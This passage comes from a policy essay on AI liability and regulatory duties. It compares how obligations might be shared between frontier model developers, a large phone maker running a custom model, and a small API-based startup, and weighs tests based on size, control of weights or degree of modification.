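- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act concentrates on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them.
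- Other senators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike liability, this could lead to changes before anyone is hurt.

Shared liability, as in the EU directive, seems better than making either firm solely liable. The deploying firm would have less reason to check its users if only the developer were liable, and the developer would have less reason to make its model safe if only the deploying firm were. Many deploying firms also couldn't pay for a major disaster. The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closest to shared liability for hacking, though much would depend on whether "operator" means the company that sells an agent or the customer that uses it.

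Kahn also raises the objections that strict liability might not work, could discourage open models and could push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that had to pay for anything people did with its downloaded weights might stop releasing them. If it also had to pay for mistakes in other firms' products, it might prefer to build those products itself so that it could control the design. A defense for harm caused by another firm's design, like the one in the EU, would reduce that incentive.

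Liability, however strict, works poorly for the largest risks. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little financial reason to reduce the damage further. For those risks, lawmakers need to impose duties that apply before a release.

### A large firm with a custom model

The three options work very differently depending on the kind of firm that deploys the model. One such firm might be a phone maker with hundreds of millions of customers that licenses a custom frontier model, trains it further and runs it on its own servers.

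Direct duties suit the deploying firm because it has the money and the engineers, and only it can test the final version, watch for misuse or switch the model off. It would need help from the developer, including the original test results and perhaps a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. A law could require the developer to provide these.

Duties on the developer alone would work only until it delivered the model. Before then, it could test the custom version and refuse to supply it without certain safeguards. Afterward, it would have little control, and a regulator might fine the developer for something the phone maker did.

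Liability would also influence the phone maker, which could afford to pay damages and would want to protect its reputation. But if its servers kept no conversations, as Apple promises for its own servers, an injured person might have no record of the model's output and no way to get one through a court order to disclose evidence.

Rules that assign the duty based on who modified the model could miss a firm that controls it. If the developer had done all the training and the phone maker only ran the finished model, the phone maker might not count as a modifier, even though it would still control the weights, the traffic and the decision to withdraw the model.

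### A small firm that uses an API

A software company with ten employees might build a coding assistant that uses a frontier model through the developer's API. Most of the duties should then stay with the developer, because ten people can't repeat its tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

Strict duties could make the developer too cautious, though. If it had to answer for every customer's product, it might refuse to supply any company that works on computer security, because investigating each one would cost more than the sales would bring in. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also warns that developers might monitor their customers much more closely, which would worry banks and law firms.

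Under the paper's test, the small company would normally have no binding duties, even if it gave the model new tools, unless it knowingly bypassed the model's refusals. The test is mostly sensible, but it leaves out some easy steps that only the company can take, such as checking its customers and telling the developer about serious misuse. Guidance would be enough to get a careful company to take these steps, but a careless one would need a rule. The rule would work best alongside duties on the developer, so that neither firm could leave the work to the other.

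Liability would achieve little if it applied only to the small company, which couldn't pay for the damage from a major attack. Shared liability would avoid that problem.

### Size, control or modification

A law has to turn these differences into a test that firms can apply. Size is a poor guide to risk, though it is easy to measure through revenue or staff numbers. A large retailer may use a frontier model only to write product descriptions, while a tiny company may sell a version with no safeguards. Because large firms can usually afford more safety work, size is more useful for deciding how demanding a firm's duty should be than whether it has one.

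Control of the weights is a better guide to which firm can secure, test or withdraw a model. A rule based on control would also cover hosts and large firms that run a custom model without changing it. The main objection is that it could penalize open models, since a student who downloads one also controls the weights. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the duty only to highly capable models that a firm offers to other people. The rule wouldn't cover the small API company, but in that case the developer holds the weights.

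How much the deploying firm modifies the model matters because a big enough change makes the developer's tests out of date. Compute is an unreliable measure of that change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A firm could also stop just below a compute limit. The gain in ability is a better measure, but the firm knows it only after making the change and running the tests.

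A law can use different tests for different duties, because no single test is adequate for all of them. The firm that controls the weights could be responsible for securing the model and withdrawing it. A firm that knowingly weakens the safeguards or greatly improves a dangerous ability could have to test the new version. The firm that deals with the users could check them and report serious misuse. Lawmakers could give small firms simpler versions of these duties.

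### Cost and innovation

Even divided duties would impose costs, and these would be hardest on small firms, which have fewer customers to spread them over. Strict rules could therefore keep some small firms out of the market and leave more of it to the largest companies. The number of firms is also a problem for regulators. Microsoft's service for using and customizing OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. If each had needed a full safety assessment, there might not have been enough qualified people to write or check the assessments, and their quality would probably have suffered.

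But putting every duty on the developer can also hold back innovation. The developer could respond by forbidding useful modifications, and its customers would become more dependent on its decisions. Liability doesn't necessarily discourage innovation, though. Viscusi and Moore reached this conclusion using an earlier economic model, cited by Laufer and colleagues, that included only one firm.

The most persuasive reason to start with few duties on deploying firms is the lack of evidence. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Governments could begin with the firms that control highly capable models or knowingly weaken their safeguards, and extend the rules if more cases appear. Even this approach should require deploying firms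 to report serious harm from the start, so that governments learn of those cases.
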